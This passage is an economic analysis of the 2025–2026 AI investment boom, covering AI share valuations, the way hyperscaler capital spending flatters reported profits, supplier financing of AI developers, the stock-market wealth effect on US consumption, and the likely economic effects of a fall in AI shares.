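Most of the gain in the AI companies' shares came from profits. If their P/E ratio had stayed the same, the shares would still have risen 153%. Enthusiasm contributed more to share prices in Europe, where earnings barely grew. Profits also drove most of the S&P 500's gain in 2025, when the index's ratio of price to expected earnings rose by only about 3%. That ratio was falling by July 2026, according to Citi's *The De-Rating Investors Should Welcome* (2026), even though companies were beating profit forecasts by a wide margin.

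The largest companies trade at a premium, but not a huge one. Lichtenberg reports that the top ten earned 34% of the index's profits in May and made up 41% of its value, which implies a P/E ratio about 35% higher than the other companies'. Investors usually pay more for faster growth, and Citi's *The Short and Long* (2026) attributes 53% of the S&P 500's expected 2026 earnings growth to the biggest technology and communications companies.

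None of this shows whether the prices are reasonable, because a P/E ratio uses a company's earnings figure without adjusting for how the profits arose or whether they will last. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Weekly Market Recap* (2026) reported that analysts expected second-quarter earnings to be 23% higher than a year before, and named scarce AI hardware as one of two shortages behind the growth. Profits that come from a shortage can disappear when supply catches up. An AI company's profits also depend on when its customers have to report their spending.

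### Why AI spending raises profits before AI earns anything

A chip seller books the revenue and profit from a sale when it delivers the chip. The buyer spreads the chip's cost over the years it expects to use it, recording part of the cost each year as an expense called depreciation. When both companies are in the same index, the sale raises the index's total profits at first and lowers them later.

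Suppose a hyperscaler buys $100 billion of chips, on which the seller's profit margin is 60%, and depreciates them over five years.

| $ billion | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 5 | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's profit | +60 | 0 | +60 |
| Buyer's depreciation | −20 | −20 | −100 |
| **Combined profit** | **+40** | **−20** | **−40** |

The five-year total is a loss of $40 billion, which is what the chips cost to make. The total is correct and follows accounting rules, but the gain comes before the losses. The table leaves out the AI revenue that the buyer needs to offset those later losses.

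If the buyer spends another $100 billion every year, combined profit falls from $40 billion in the first year to $20 billion in the second and zero in the third. It becomes a loss of $20 billion in the fourth year and $40 billion in every year after that, unless AI brings in enough revenue. But if spending grows by more than about 35% a year, profit on new sales always exceeds depreciation, so combined profit never turns negative even if AI earns nothing.

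Actual spending has grown faster than that. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle from company filings and forecasts. This spending rose 69% in 2025 and will nearly double in 2026 if the companies follow their plans. The 2027 figure is the researchers' estimate. The bottom row of the next table assumes half of the spending goes on equipment with a 60% margin and a five-year life, and excludes anything bought before 2024. The last column assumes spending stops growing.

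| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028, if spending is flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of the five companies | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 | 1,090 |
| Effect on combined profit, before AI revenue | +45 | +54 | +90 | +82 | −27 |

The boost to profits starts to shrink in 2027, while spending is still growing by 44%. One year of flat spending then turns an $82 billion gain into a $27 billion loss. The real effect on US indexes would be smaller, because some of the sellers are foreign companies such as Samsung. The timing also depends on the accounting. If AI equipment lasts four years, as Wachter and Wachter assume, the first-year gain in the simple example would be $35 billion and the later losses would be $25 billion a year.

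Buying chips reduces a firm's cash flow sooner than it reduces profit, because the firm usually pays for the chips long before it has finished depreciating them. In July 2026 Alphabet reported its first quarter of negative free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) since going public (J.P. Morgan, 2026). Its cloud revenue was growing strongly at the time.

Some costs do not yet appear in the companies' accounts. Microsoft's commitments under leases that had not begun rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter. Meta will rent its Hyperion data center in Louisiana from a joint venture in which it owns 20%. The majority owner, set up by the investment firm Blue Owl, borrowed $27 billion for construction, and Meta's leases begin when the site is finished in 2029. Cembalest calculates that adding this debt to Meta's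 own would raise its net debt to 63% of its annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. The figure for the median S&P 500 company is about 200%, so Meta can afford it. But investors who look only at Meta's reported debt and depreciation will underestimate what it has promised to pay.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

Some of the demand for computing comes from AI developers whose suppliers are also their investors. Microsoft put more than $13 billion into OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, as Carpinelli and colleagues note. The developers spend much of what they raise on computing, often from these investors.

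Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends all of it on computing that costs the cloud company $4 billion to provide. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue, $6 billion of profit and a stake worth $10 billion, but its cash has fallen by $4 billion. The stake may be worth far more if the developer does well. If the developer fails, the cloud company writes off the $10 billion and has lost $4 billion overall, after reporting a profit for years. In some cases accounting rules reduce this effect by requiring an investor with a large enough stake to report part of the developer's losses as they occur.

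Suppliers in many industries finance their customers, as carmakers do when they lend to car buyers. The arrangement is sound if the customer can eventually pay out of its own income, which for AI developers depends on how much they earn from outside customers. In January 2026 Carpinelli and colleagues called this part of the industry "particularly opaque", because OpenAI and Anthropic were private and Google and Meta did not report their AI laboratories' results separately.

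Oracle's contract with OpenAI carries a similar risk, even without an investment. OpenAI agreed to pay $60 billion a year for data centers Oracle had not yet built. According to Cembalest, OpenAI did not yet earn that money. Oracle borrowed heavily to build the data centers. Between September and late December 2025, its shares fell about 35%, and the extra interest that lenders demanded rose by 0.9 percentage points. Investors evidently saw this risk and priced it in.

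Forecasts of spending also depend on the same few developers. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate that Amazon will invest $285 billion in 2027 partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use a combined seven gigawatts of Amazon's chips. If either developer could not raise enough money, Amazon would have less reason to invest, and its suppliers' sales would fall.

### Whether AI shares are overvalued

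Economists usually define a bubble as the part of a price that expected future cash flows can't justify. The justified value is hard to measure because it depends on profits many years away and on the return investors require. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reviews the methods researchers use to get around this problem and proposes combining five kinds of evidence: each company's exposure to AI, its fundamental value, the behavior of its share price, the amount of hype, and whether its capital spending can pay for itself. The paper sets out this design but runs no tests, so it provides no statistical findings.

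One popular method looks for explosive growth in prices. In simplified form, the researcher estimates

$$\Delta y_t = \alpha + \beta\, y_{t-1} + \text{error}$$

where *y* is usually the logarithm of the price and Δ*y* is its change since the previous period. If β is above zero, growth speeds up as the price gets higher, as it would if buyers were chasing recent gains. The test can't tell a bubble from a company whose profits are exploding, a limit that Wang and Chen acknowledge. For AI companies this matters a lot, since their earnings grew 153% in three years. It makes more sense to run the test on P/E ratios, which rose much less.

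The case against a bubble rests on those earnings. In the first quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, Nvidia reported revenue of $81.6 billion, including $75.2 billion from data centers. Cembalest calculates that technology valuations at the start of 2026 were about half their dot-com peak, and that young, unprofitable companies made up much less of the market than they did then. In December 2025, UBS's *US equities have room to rally further* reported no evidence of an investment bubble and argued that infrastructure spending normally runs ahead of application revenue. These comparisons all use current or forecast profits, which spending on AI equipment has inflated for now. Chipmakers' P/E ratios would be much higher if their sales returned to 2024 levels.

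The research firm Continuum Economics considers the technology and communications sectors "clearly overvalued" because their ratio of price to expected earnings is well above its 2020 peak. Storm (2026), in *Russell's Teapot*, argues that the US had reached the peak of an AI bubble by April 2026. He cites cash shortages at AI companies, a developing price war, trouble in private lending, and a mixture of inflation and weak growth. The evidence since then is mixed. Interest rates rose and Alphabet's cash flow turned negative, which fits his argument. But Korinek and McKelvey found that computing was getting more expensive in May, which is hard to reconcile with a price war among the companies that rent it out. The economy also grew quickly in the third quarter.

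In a simpler calculation, Ben Snider of Goldman Sachs estimated in January 2026 how much profit the big technology companies would need to justify their spending. Fortune (2026) reported his finding that they would have to earn over $1 trillion a year to maintain the returns their investors were used to. Analysts expected them to earn $450 billion in 2026. Snider assumed that capital expenditure would average $500 billion a year from 2025 to 2027, but the figures from Wachter and Wachter now put the average at about $740 billion. If the required profit rose in proportion to spending, it would be about $1.5 trillion a year. The companies could earn less than that and still be profitable, but their shares would then be worth less than investors had assumed.

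Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They see the greatest risk in privately held AI developers, software companies with thin profits and speculative data centers, and the least in established chip and cloud companies with large revenues. Separating these groups is sensible, but it makes the chipmakers look safer than they are, because their revenues come from the riskier groups and from the hyperscalers that serve them. Cambridge Associates argues that spending by five hyperscalers drives so much of the market's earnings that a slowdown would hurt many companies that now appear unrelated.

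### What the spending implies about managers' beliefs

Wachter and Wachter assume that the companies' managers know what they are doing, and work out how much more productive AI must have become to justify the companies' investment.

In their model, a company buys equipment until the last dollar's expected return just covers wear and the cost of capital. The amount of equipment it wants is proportional to its productivity, so a company that wants three times as much equipment must believe that its productivity has tripled. The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced equipment wearing out at 25% a year, they owned $620 billion of it. From 2024 through 2027 they will have invested about $2,452 billion. If *x* is the factor by which productivity rose, then

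$$620 \times \left[\,0.25 + (x - 1) + 0.75x\,\right] = 2{,}452$$

The first term in the brackets is the cost of replacing a year's wear on the old equipment, the second is the cost of the expansion, and the third is the cost of replacing three years' wear on the larger stock. The solution is *x* ≈ 2.7. If productivity in the AI sector has risen less than that, the investment will lose money.

This is evidence of what managers believe, and Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers can be wrong, citing the surplus of fiber-optic cable that telecom companies laid in the late 1990s. They add that competing companies may each build for a share of the market that they can't all win. As a check, they repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the sole survivor. The answers range from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so competition alone doesn't explain the spending. The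 result also depends heavily on investment in 2027, which makes up 44% of the total and hasn't happened yet.

Wachter and Wachter apply similar reasoning to share prices. In May 2026 the dividends on the S&P 500 were 1.06% of its price. In a standard formula, this yield equals the return investors require minus the long-run growth rate of dividends. They put the required return at about 8% after inflation, so dividends would have to grow by about 7% a year, far faster than the US economy ever has over a long period. In their model, that pace is possible if AI has a 4% chance each year of another 2.7-fold leap.

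Share prices may be high because investors expect extraordinary growth, or because they have settled for lower returns. The 8% consists of a 2.7% yield on inflation-protected government bonds plus a 5% reward for the risk of owning shares, rounded up. If investors now accept a 3% reward for that risk, the necessary growth rate falls to about 4.6%. Companies also return cash by buying back their own shares, which the dividend yield leaves out.

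In one of Wachter and Wachter's scenarios, the 2.7-fold gain is real but no further leap arrives by 2030. AI raises GDP by about 5%, and the hyperscalers cut their investment to $441 billion a year, 60% below its 2027 level, because they already have the equipment they need. A chipmaker whose share price assumed that 2027 sales would continue would have been badly overvalued, even though its customers were right about AI.

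## How rising share prices raise consumer spending

When share prices rise, shareholders tend to spend more, whether or not the higher prices turn out to be justified. Economists call this the wealth effect. It means AI can add to US growth through share prices as well as through investment. Recent estimates of how much people spend out of each extra dollar of share wealth range from less than 1 cent to 5 cents.

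### From a share gain to a vacation

Suppose a couple earns $200,000 a year after tax, spends $170,000 and saves $30,000. Their shares, mostly in retirement accounts, rise from $1 million to $1.2 million. Without selling any shares, they can save $24,000 next year instead of $30,000 and spend the other $6,000 on a vacation. The extra spending equals 3 cents for every dollar their shares gained. The national accounts do not count a rise in share prices as income, so the couple's saving rate falls from 15% to 12%.

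Bigot and Espic (2026) describe two further channels in *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*, a study for the French central bank. Households whose shares have gained value can borrow more easily and feel less need to save for emergencies. Spending takes time to respond, because people wait to see whether a gain will last, and many think of their retirement accounts as money they can't touch yet.

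The size of the effect is

$$\Delta C = m \times \Delta W$$

where Δ*W* is the change in share wealth, *m* is the amount spent per extra dollar and Δ*C* is the resulting change in yearly spending. A $5 trillion gain at 3 cents per dollar raises spending by $150 billion a year. Americans were spending at an annual rate of about $22.5 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026), so the increase is about 0.7%. That is a little under 0.5% of GDP if everything they buy is made in the US. If spending takes two years to reach its new level, the gain adds nearly a quarter of a point to GDP growth in each of those years. It adds nothing in the third year unless shares rise again.

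Peck and Phillips (2026), in *AI wealth effect*, report that households' shareholdings, including those in funds and retirement plans, rose by $10.71 trillion in the second quarter of 2026. If households eventually spend an extra 3 cents a year for each dollar gained, their yearly spending would rise by about $320 billion, or 1.4%. At 1 cent, it would rise by 0.5%.

### Measuring the cents per dollar

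Share prices and consumer spending often rise together without one causing the other. Good news about the economy raises share prices and encourages people who own no shares to spend more because they expect a raise.

In *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (2021), Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek compared US counties to see how changes in stock market wealth affect local jobs and pay. They estimated each county's shareholdings from the dividends on residents' tax returns, added an allowance for retirement accounts, and calculated how much the county gained or lost when the national market moved. Seven quarters after a stock market gain equal to 1% of a county's labor income, total pay in the county was about 0.022% higher.

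The extra jobs were in businesses that serve local customers, and home building also responded strongly. Employment did not rise in industries that sell to the whole country. This pattern fits higher spending by local shareholders, whereas good news about the national economy should have helped factories too.

To get from pay to spending, Chodorow-Reich and colleagues used the relationship

$$\text{response of local pay} \approx m \times \text{local multiplier} \times \text{labor's share of income}$$

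and took the last two terms from earlier research. The answer was 3.2 cents a year, two years after the gain. If the true local multiplier is 10% higher than they assumed, the answer falls by about 10%. The method also assumes that wealthy counties don't respond unusually strongly to something else that moves with the market. The researchers controlled for several candidates, including house prices.

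*Stock Market Returns and Consumption* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Majlesi, 2020) uses much more detailed data, from Sweden. Sweden taxed wealth until 2007, so the authorities recorded every share and fund that each household held outside retirement accounts. The researchers calculated a household's spending as the income it had not saved or used to pay off debt. They compared changes in households' spending with the returns on their shares. Someone planning to buy a car might sell shares first, so the researchers calculated each household's gains as if it had kept its earlier portfolio.

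The wealthiest 30% of Swedish households spent about 3 cents of each dollar they gained from rising share prices. The poorer half spent about 23 cents, but they owned less than 7% of all shares, so they added at most 1.6 cents to the national average. Households spent 40 to 60 cents of each dollar of dividends, even though a dividend and a price gain of the same size make a shareholder equally rich. The difference matters for the AI boom because nearly all the wealth from it has come as higher share prices, and the S&P 500 pays dividends of only about 1% a year.

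More recent American estimates are lower. Beach, Gamber and Moran (2025), in *Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending*, a Federal Reserve Board note, compared national consumption with income and household wealth of all kinds. They found that spending per dollar of wealth fell from 3.3 cents before 2012 to 2.7 cents afterward. They attribute the fall to growing concentration of wealth. The fifth of households with the highest incomes spend only 0.8 cents per dollar, and everyone else spends 7.5 cents, so the average is

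$$m = 0.8s + 7.5(1-s)$$

where *s* is the top fifth's share of wealth. An average of 2.7 cents implies that *s* is about 72%. When Beach and colleagues divided wealth by type instead, they got about 5 cents for housing and just over 1 cent for shares.

National totals can hide a wealth effect, though. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues point out that if the Fed offsets the extra demand from a rising market, total consumption may barely change even when shareholders spend more. One cent is therefore probably too low an estimate of how much more shareholders spend, but it may be a fair estimate of the change in total spending once interest rates have adjusted.

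The same objection applies to an estimate by Jason Furman, the Harvard economist behind the 92% figure. He puts the effect at 1 cent since the pandemic, because consumption is not an especially large share of GDP despite the huge rise in share wealth. Baker (2026), in *Mysteries of the AI Bubble*, offers another explanation for why consumption is not higher. House prices have risen about 20% more than rents since the pandemic, and buyers may think of the extra cost as spending, although the national accounts treat buying a home as investment. Baker calculates that counting the extra cost as consumption would add about $530 billion a year. He calls the idea speculative, and the figure looks too high because it applies the 20% to all homeowners, including the many who bought earlier and whose fixed mortgage payments have not changed.

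Some researchers think the effect has become stronger. Ma (2025) reported in Fortune an estimate that spending rises by 5 cents per extra dollar of share wealth, up from less than 2 cents in 2010. Mitra and Rapach (2026), in *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, a paper from the Atlanta Fed, also find a stronger response over time. Some of the disagreement may arise because the effect can be measured per dollar of wealth or per percentage rise in the market. If share wealth doubles relative to consumption while spending per dollar falls by a fifth, a 10% rise in the market adds 60% more to consumption, in percentage terms, than it used to.

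| Estimate | Evidence | Cents per dollar of share wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Chodorow-Reich and colleagues | US counties | 3.2 |
| Di Maggio and colleagues | Swedish households, wealthiest 30% | About 3 |
| Beach and colleagues | US national totals | Just over 1 |
| Furman, reported by Baker | US national totals since the pandemic | 1 |
| Estimate reported by Ma | US consumers | 5 |

The two studies that best separate cause from effect both give estimates of about 3 cents of extra spending for each extra dollar of share wealth. But the Swedish study's data end in 2007, and neither covers the AI boom. A range of 1 to 3 cents seems reasonable for the US today.

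### Who owns the shares and who does the spending

Most American families own some shares, usually through a retirement account, but most own few. Wealthy households hold about 87% of company shares, according to an RBC Economics figure reported by Briefs, and the poorer half of the country holds about 1%. Shares now make up more of households' assets than real estate does, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the K-shaped economy*, by the bank Pictet. Econbrowser estimates that shares and mutual funds were 31% of household net worth in the fall of 2026, compared with 26% in 2000.

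Share ownership is also concentrated among people with high incomes. The accounting firm RSM's *Surging equities and the trickle up economy* (2026) combined Fed data on who owns shares with the spending estimates from Beach and colleagues. It concluded that a $1 trillion gain in share values raises spending by about $8 billion, or 0.8 cents per dollar. That looks a little low, because the formula above would give about 1.5 cents even if the top fifth by income owned 90% of all shares.

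Sources agree less about how much of the spending high earners do. The research firm Moody's Analytics estimated that the top 10% of earners account for nearly half of all consumption, and many articles repeat the figure, including MarketMinute's *The Wealth Dividend* (2026). The figure is hard to believe. The US has roughly 135 million households, so half of $22.5 trillion would be more than $800,000 for each household in the top tenth, and most of them earn far less than that. The Labor Department's spending survey puts the share of the whole top fifth at roughly 40%, though surveys tend to miss the very rich.

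Economists also disagree about whether high earners have driven recent growth. In August 2025, Boston Fed researchers found that credit card spending was climbing sharply among people earning over $120,000 but only modestly among the lowest earners (reported in Axios, *The economic party rolls on for the rich*, 2025). Two months later, Klein argued in *Inside America's Consumption Recovery* (2025) that the rebound in spending was fairly broad and that richer consumers' contribution was not unusually large.

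The evidence for 2026 is mixed too. Baker notes that consumption grew at a 3.8% rate in the third quarter, on the first estimate, while total wages, adjusted for inflation, had risen only 0.6% over the year. He infers that richer households were spending their share gains. Restaurant spending rose at an 8.8% rate, which is consistent with his explanation, but spending at fast-food restaurants also rose. Credit card purchases at luxury brands were 6% lower in September than a year before, according to International Business Times' *Wealthy Americans Are Pulling Back* (2026). Luxury brands are a small part of what rich people buy, but their sales should be among the first to rise if share gains are increasing spending.

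### Did wealth supply half of consumption growth in 2025?

Bigot and Espic estimate that rising household wealth accounted for about half of the 2.1% growth in US consumption in 2025, or roughly one percentage point. The estimate covers all household wealth, not just AI shares.

They used an error correction model, which assumes that consumption drifts toward a level that income and wealth can support. In simplified form,

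$$\Delta c_t = \text{short-run effects} - \lambda\,(c_{t-1} - c^{*}_{t-1})$$

Here *c* is consumption, *c\** is its long-run level and λ is the fraction of the gap between them that closes each quarter. The short-run effects come from changes in income, government transfers, household credit, unemployment and the S&P 500. The long-run level depends on income and, separately, on the wealth of the top fifth of households by income and the wealth of all other households. Bigot and Espic fitted the model to data from 1990 to 2019, then used it to split the growth in 2025 into the contributions of these factors.

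Simple arithmetic can check whether the result is plausible. Household wealth is about eight times yearly consumption, and Econbrowser reports that it grew 5% in 2025 after inflation. At 2.7 cents per dollar, the average for all wealth in Beach and colleagues' study, the contribution to consumption growth is

$$0.027 \times 8 \times 5 \approx 1.1 \text{ points}$$

This nearly matches Bigot and Espic's answer, but it relies on an average that includes housing. If most of the gain came from shares and people spent 1 cent of each dollar gained, the contribution would fall to 0.4 points.

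*With the rise of generative artificial intelligence, digital investment is contributing more* (2026), from the French statistics office INSEE, uses a very similar model but finds a much smaller effect. It also fits an error correction model to data from 1990 to 2019, and estimates that financial wealth added only 0.2 points to US consumption growth in 2025 and 0.1 points to GDP growth. INSEE did not separate rich households from others. It also measured wealth relative to income, so wealth that merely keeps up with income contributes nothing. Bigot and Espic probably attribute some of that ordinary growth to wealth.

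INSEE's figure may be too low. Its model predicted consumption growth of 1.7%, but INSEE puts actual growth at 2.6%, and some of the unexplained 0.9 points could be spending out of wealth. The estimated speed of adjustment also varies greatly with the sample period. Using data through 2019, INSEE found that 6% of the gap closes each quarter, or 22% in a year. With data ending in 2011, the figure was 21% a quarter, or 61% in a year, which nearly triples the estimated one-year effect of the same share gain.

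The S&P 500 may predict consumption because investors foresee higher incomes. Both models are fitted to national totals, so they would attribute some of that extra spending to share prices, a problem Chodorow-Reich and colleagues set out to avoid. Bigot and Espic also assume that households respond to wealth as they did before 2020, which Furman disputes, so their "half" is best read as a high estimate. If households spend 2 cents per extra dollar of wealth, the same calculation gives 0.8 points, or nearly two-fifths of consumption growth. Oxford Economics' *US Consumers still riding the “wealth effect” coattails* (2025) attributes a slightly smaller share to wealth, almost a third of the increase in consumer spending since the pandemic began.

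### The part that comes from AI shares

AI-related assets produced nearly half of a year's increase in Americans' wealth, according to The Economist's *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark*. They probably produced a smaller share of the spending that came from wealth, because people seem to spend more of each dollar they gain on housing than on shares. Suppose household wealth rises by $10 trillion, of which $5 trillion is AI shares, $3 trillion other shares and $2 trillion housing. If people spend the same fraction of their gains on all shares and a larger fraction of their gains on housing, AI shares account for less than half of the extra spending.

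| Type of wealth | Gain ($ trillion) | Extra spending at 3 cents for everything ($ billion) | Extra spending at 1 cent for shares and 5 for housing ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares | 5 | 150 | 50 |
| Other shares | 3 | 90 | 30 |
| Housing | 2 | 60 | 100 |
| **AI's part of the total** | **50%** | **50%** | **28%** |

INSEE adds that gains in the share prices of a few huge technology companies go largely to very well-off people, who spend little of those gains. The most extreme example is founders who own billions of dollars of their own company's shares. Ordinary savers also own shares in these companies through index funds, but in small amounts.

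*AI capex and the 'wealth effect' from tech stocks (like Nvidia)* (Edwards, 2026) reports an estimate by Pantheon Macroeconomics of the effect of technology shares alone. Households' holdings of the "Magnificent 7" companies grew by $3.8 trillion in 2025. Pantheon calculated that this had raised consumption growth by 0.4 percentage points by the fourth quarter, and GDP growth by 0.3 points. Consumption was about $21 trillion that year, so Pantheon must have assumed that people quickly spend a little over 2 cents of each dollar of added wealth. The seven companies are a rough stand-in for AI, since they include Apple and Tesla but leave out chipmakers such as Broadcom and Micron.

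The effect may have grown in 2026. Households gained $10.71 trillion in the second quarter. If AI shares supplied three-quarters of that, and each dollar gained raises annual spending by 1 to 3 cents, spending would eventually rise by $80 billion to $240 billion a year. Spread over two years, that increase would add 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points a year to GDP growth. The fall in AI shares in November has removed some of those gains.

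### Adding the wealth effect to investment

Pantheon estimated that AI investment contributed about 0.4 percentage points, or nearly a fifth, of the 2.2% growth in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025. Adding 0.3 points from the wealth effect brings AI's share of growth to about a third. By May 2026 Pantheon estimated that investment directly added only about 0.2 points, which would reduce the combined share to less than a quarter. Oxford Economics also estimated AI's share at a third in August 2026, and PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) lists share gains among the reasons.

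The next table adds the wealth effect to the rough estimate of AI's net investment contribution over the four quarters to early 2026, when growth averaged 2.7%. It uses the $3.8 trillion gain from 2025 and assumes that spending responds within the year.

| Spending per dollar of gain | Net investment (points) | Wealth effect (points) | Total (points) | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wealth effect | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 | 16% |
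| 1 cent | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 20% |
| 2 cents | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 25% |
| 3 cents | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 30% |

The wealth effect could therefore nearly double AI's contribution or be smaller than the next revision to GDP. The totals are also probably too high, because the investment figure subtracts imports but the wealth figure includes spending on imported goods. They also combine a record of what companies bought with an estimate of how much spending rising share prices caused. If a tenth of that extra spending went on imports, the 0.25 points in the 2-cent row would fall to about 0.23.

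The bigger difficulty is that the AI boom can displace other spending. "You can't just take out AI and leave everything else unchanged," Michael Feroli of JPMorgan Chase said, as quoted by PYMNTS. Shareholders' extra spending can crowd out other people's, just as data centers can crowd out home building. Without the boom, lower interest rates would also have raised the value of houses and of other companies' shares. Housing matters most because people spend more of each dollar they gain from it than from shares. If the boom lowered home values by $500 billion, and people cut spending by 5 cents for each dollar lost, it reduced spending by $25 billion. That would cancel about two-thirds of the $38 billion in extra spending from the $3.8 trillion share gain, assuming shareholders spend 1 cent of each dollar gained.

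AI investment and the share gains also depend on each other. Investors value AI shares partly for the profits that data center spending creates, so if the hyperscalers cut that spending, shareholders would also lose wealth.

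## What a large fall in AI shares would do to the economy

If AI shares fell steeply, shareholders would spend less, companies would cancel data centers, lenders would charge more interest, and governments would collect less tax. The bond market would react the same day, but most of the other effects would take months or years, so the economy could look healthy for some time after a crash.

### What happens first and what happens later

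Shares made up about 31% of household net worth in the fall of 2026, or roughly $55 trillion. A 20% fall in all US shares would cost households $11 trillion. If they cut their yearly spending by 1 to 3 cents for each dollar lost, annual consumption would fall by $110 billion to $330 billion, or 0.3% to 1% of GDP. A 20% fall in AI companies' shares alone would have about half the effect, since these companies, broadly defined, make up around half of the S&P 500.

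The full effect would take about two years to appear, though technology workers paid partly in shares would probably cut their spending sooner. The loss would also affect other countries, because US consumer spending equals nearly 20% of world GDP, according to S&P Global (2025).

A company that wants to save money quickly can delay buying servers, but a half-finished building is usually worth completing. In the earlier example of a $4.5 million data center, canceling only the imported rack would leave GDP unchanged, and canceling the building too would lower GDP by at most $1.5 million. A cut in AI-related investment therefore lowers GDP by much less than the amount cut, and much of the loss may come a year or more after companies cancel their first orders.

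A slump in Nvidia's sales would reduce gross domestic income more than GDP, which misses most of the profit on the company's foreign-made chips.

Tax receipts also react slowly. Investors owe capital gains tax only when they sell at a profit, and many pay it the following April. In the last technology crash, federal tax on capital gains fell from about $127 billion for 2000 to about $49 billion for 2002. The federal government can borrow to cover such a gap, but most states have to balance their budgets. Those that rely on rich taxpayers, such as California, might have to cut spending or raise taxes a year or so later. Corporate tax receipts could briefly rise, because companies can now deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year they buy it. A hyperscaler that buys fewer servers therefore reports a larger taxable profit.

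A crash would also free up some of the construction workers, chips and electricity that data centers have been using. Home building could recover if mortgage rates fell, but homebuilders need months to find land, permits and crews.

| Effect | Likely start | Likely full effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies pay more to borrow | Same day | Over several years, as old debts come due |
| Companies order fewer servers | Within one to three quarters | About a year |
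| Households spend less | Within one or two quarters | About two years |
| Data center construction falls | After two to four quarters | Two years or more |
| Governments collect less tax | Next quarterly payments | After the following April |

### Growth slows even if AI spending only levels off

AI can stop adding to growth even if AI shares don't crash. Suppose an economy has a GDP of $30,000 billion and imports half of what it spends on AI-related investment. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table measures every change against this GDP.

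| Year | AI-related investment ($ billion) | Change in investment | Change in imports | Contribution to GDP growth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 600 | +200 | +100 | +0.33 |
| 3 | 800 | +200 | +100 | +0.33 |
| 4 | 800 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 600 | −200 | −100 | −0.33 |

In year 4, companies match their record spending of the year before, so their investment adds nothing to growth. If the rest of the economy adds a steady 2 points, growth slows from 2.3% to 2%, and then to 1.7% in year 5. Companies invest $600 billion in both year 2 and year 5, but this raises growth in year 2 because spending is up from the year before, and lowers it in year 5 because spending is down.

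Investment growth also slowed during 2025, even though companies spent more on technology each quarter. Carpinelli and colleagues report that technology investment grew at annualized rates of 36%, 20% and 5% in the first three quarters. Its contribution to growth in total private fixed investment fell from 7.6 percentage points to 4.5 and then 1.3, and total investment growth slowed from 7.1% to 1%.

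The same thing could happen on a larger scale if current forecasts are right. If hyperscaler capex levels off at the expected 3% of GDP while the economy grows 2% a year, it will add about 0.06 points to annual growth, before subtracting imports. Forecasters don't think this would cause a recession. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate, but still predicts US growth of 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, according to *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026).

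Share prices work the same way, because households need new gains to keep increasing their spending. In August, Econbrowser calculated that if real household wealth stayed flat in 2026, consumption growth would be about one percentage point lower than in 2025 and GDP growth about two-thirds of a point lower. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 between June and December would have kept wealth flat. But the calculation uses Bigot and Espic's high estimate of the wealth effect. On INSEE's estimate, GDP growth would be only about 0.1 points lower.

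### Borrowing to build data centers

The biggest technology companies paid for most of the early boom out of their profits, but that has become harder as their spending has grown. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) puts their spending on AI infrastructure at about $420 billion in 2025, and projects AI-related investment of close to $600 billion in the US alone in 2026. If S&P's forecast of negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 is right, the biggest spenders will have to borrow or run down their savings.

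Hyperscalers mostly issue ordinary bonds, backed by income from all their businesses. Specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave, often called neoclouds, have little other income, so they borrow against their chips and customer contracts. Some data centers belong to separate companies that borrow to build them and repay the loans from the rent, as at Meta's site in Louisiana.

A loan against chips is risky because chips lose value quickly. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) found that the computing power a dollar buys in leading AI chips has grown 49% a year, according to *全球经济面临哪些AI风险* (冯, 2026). If a used chip's price depended only on the work it could do, a $100 chip would be worth $67 after a year and $45 after two. A neocloud that borrowed $70 million to buy $100 million of chips and repaid $14 million a year would owe $42 million after two years, against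 chips worth $45 million.

| End of year | Loan outstanding ($ million) | Value of the chips | Value if demand for computing slumps by 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 67 | 47 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 | 32 |
| 3 | 28 | 30 | 21 |

Without a slump, the chips are always worth slightly more than the loan. If chip prices fall by 30%, the chips no longer cover the loan, and the lender may demand more collateral or refuse to lend again. If a neocloud then sells chips to raise cash, it lowers the value of its competitors' chips too. This did not happen while computing was scarce, and rents were still rising in the spring of 2026. The risk grows as supply catches up with demand.

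The OECD also warned about circular financing, in which AI companies invest in their own customers, according to Eastmoney's *经合组织上调今明两年全球增长预期* (2026). Companies unconnected to AI could also suffer if lenders became more cautious in general. In the IMF's main crash scenario, the extra interest that companies pay for risk rises by 0.75 percentage points, 15 times what Goldman Sachs analysts thought AI borrowing had added to other companies' costs by August. An increase that large would cost other companies far more than they would save from the end of AI borrowing, unless government bond yields fell a long way.

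### What the published scenarios assume

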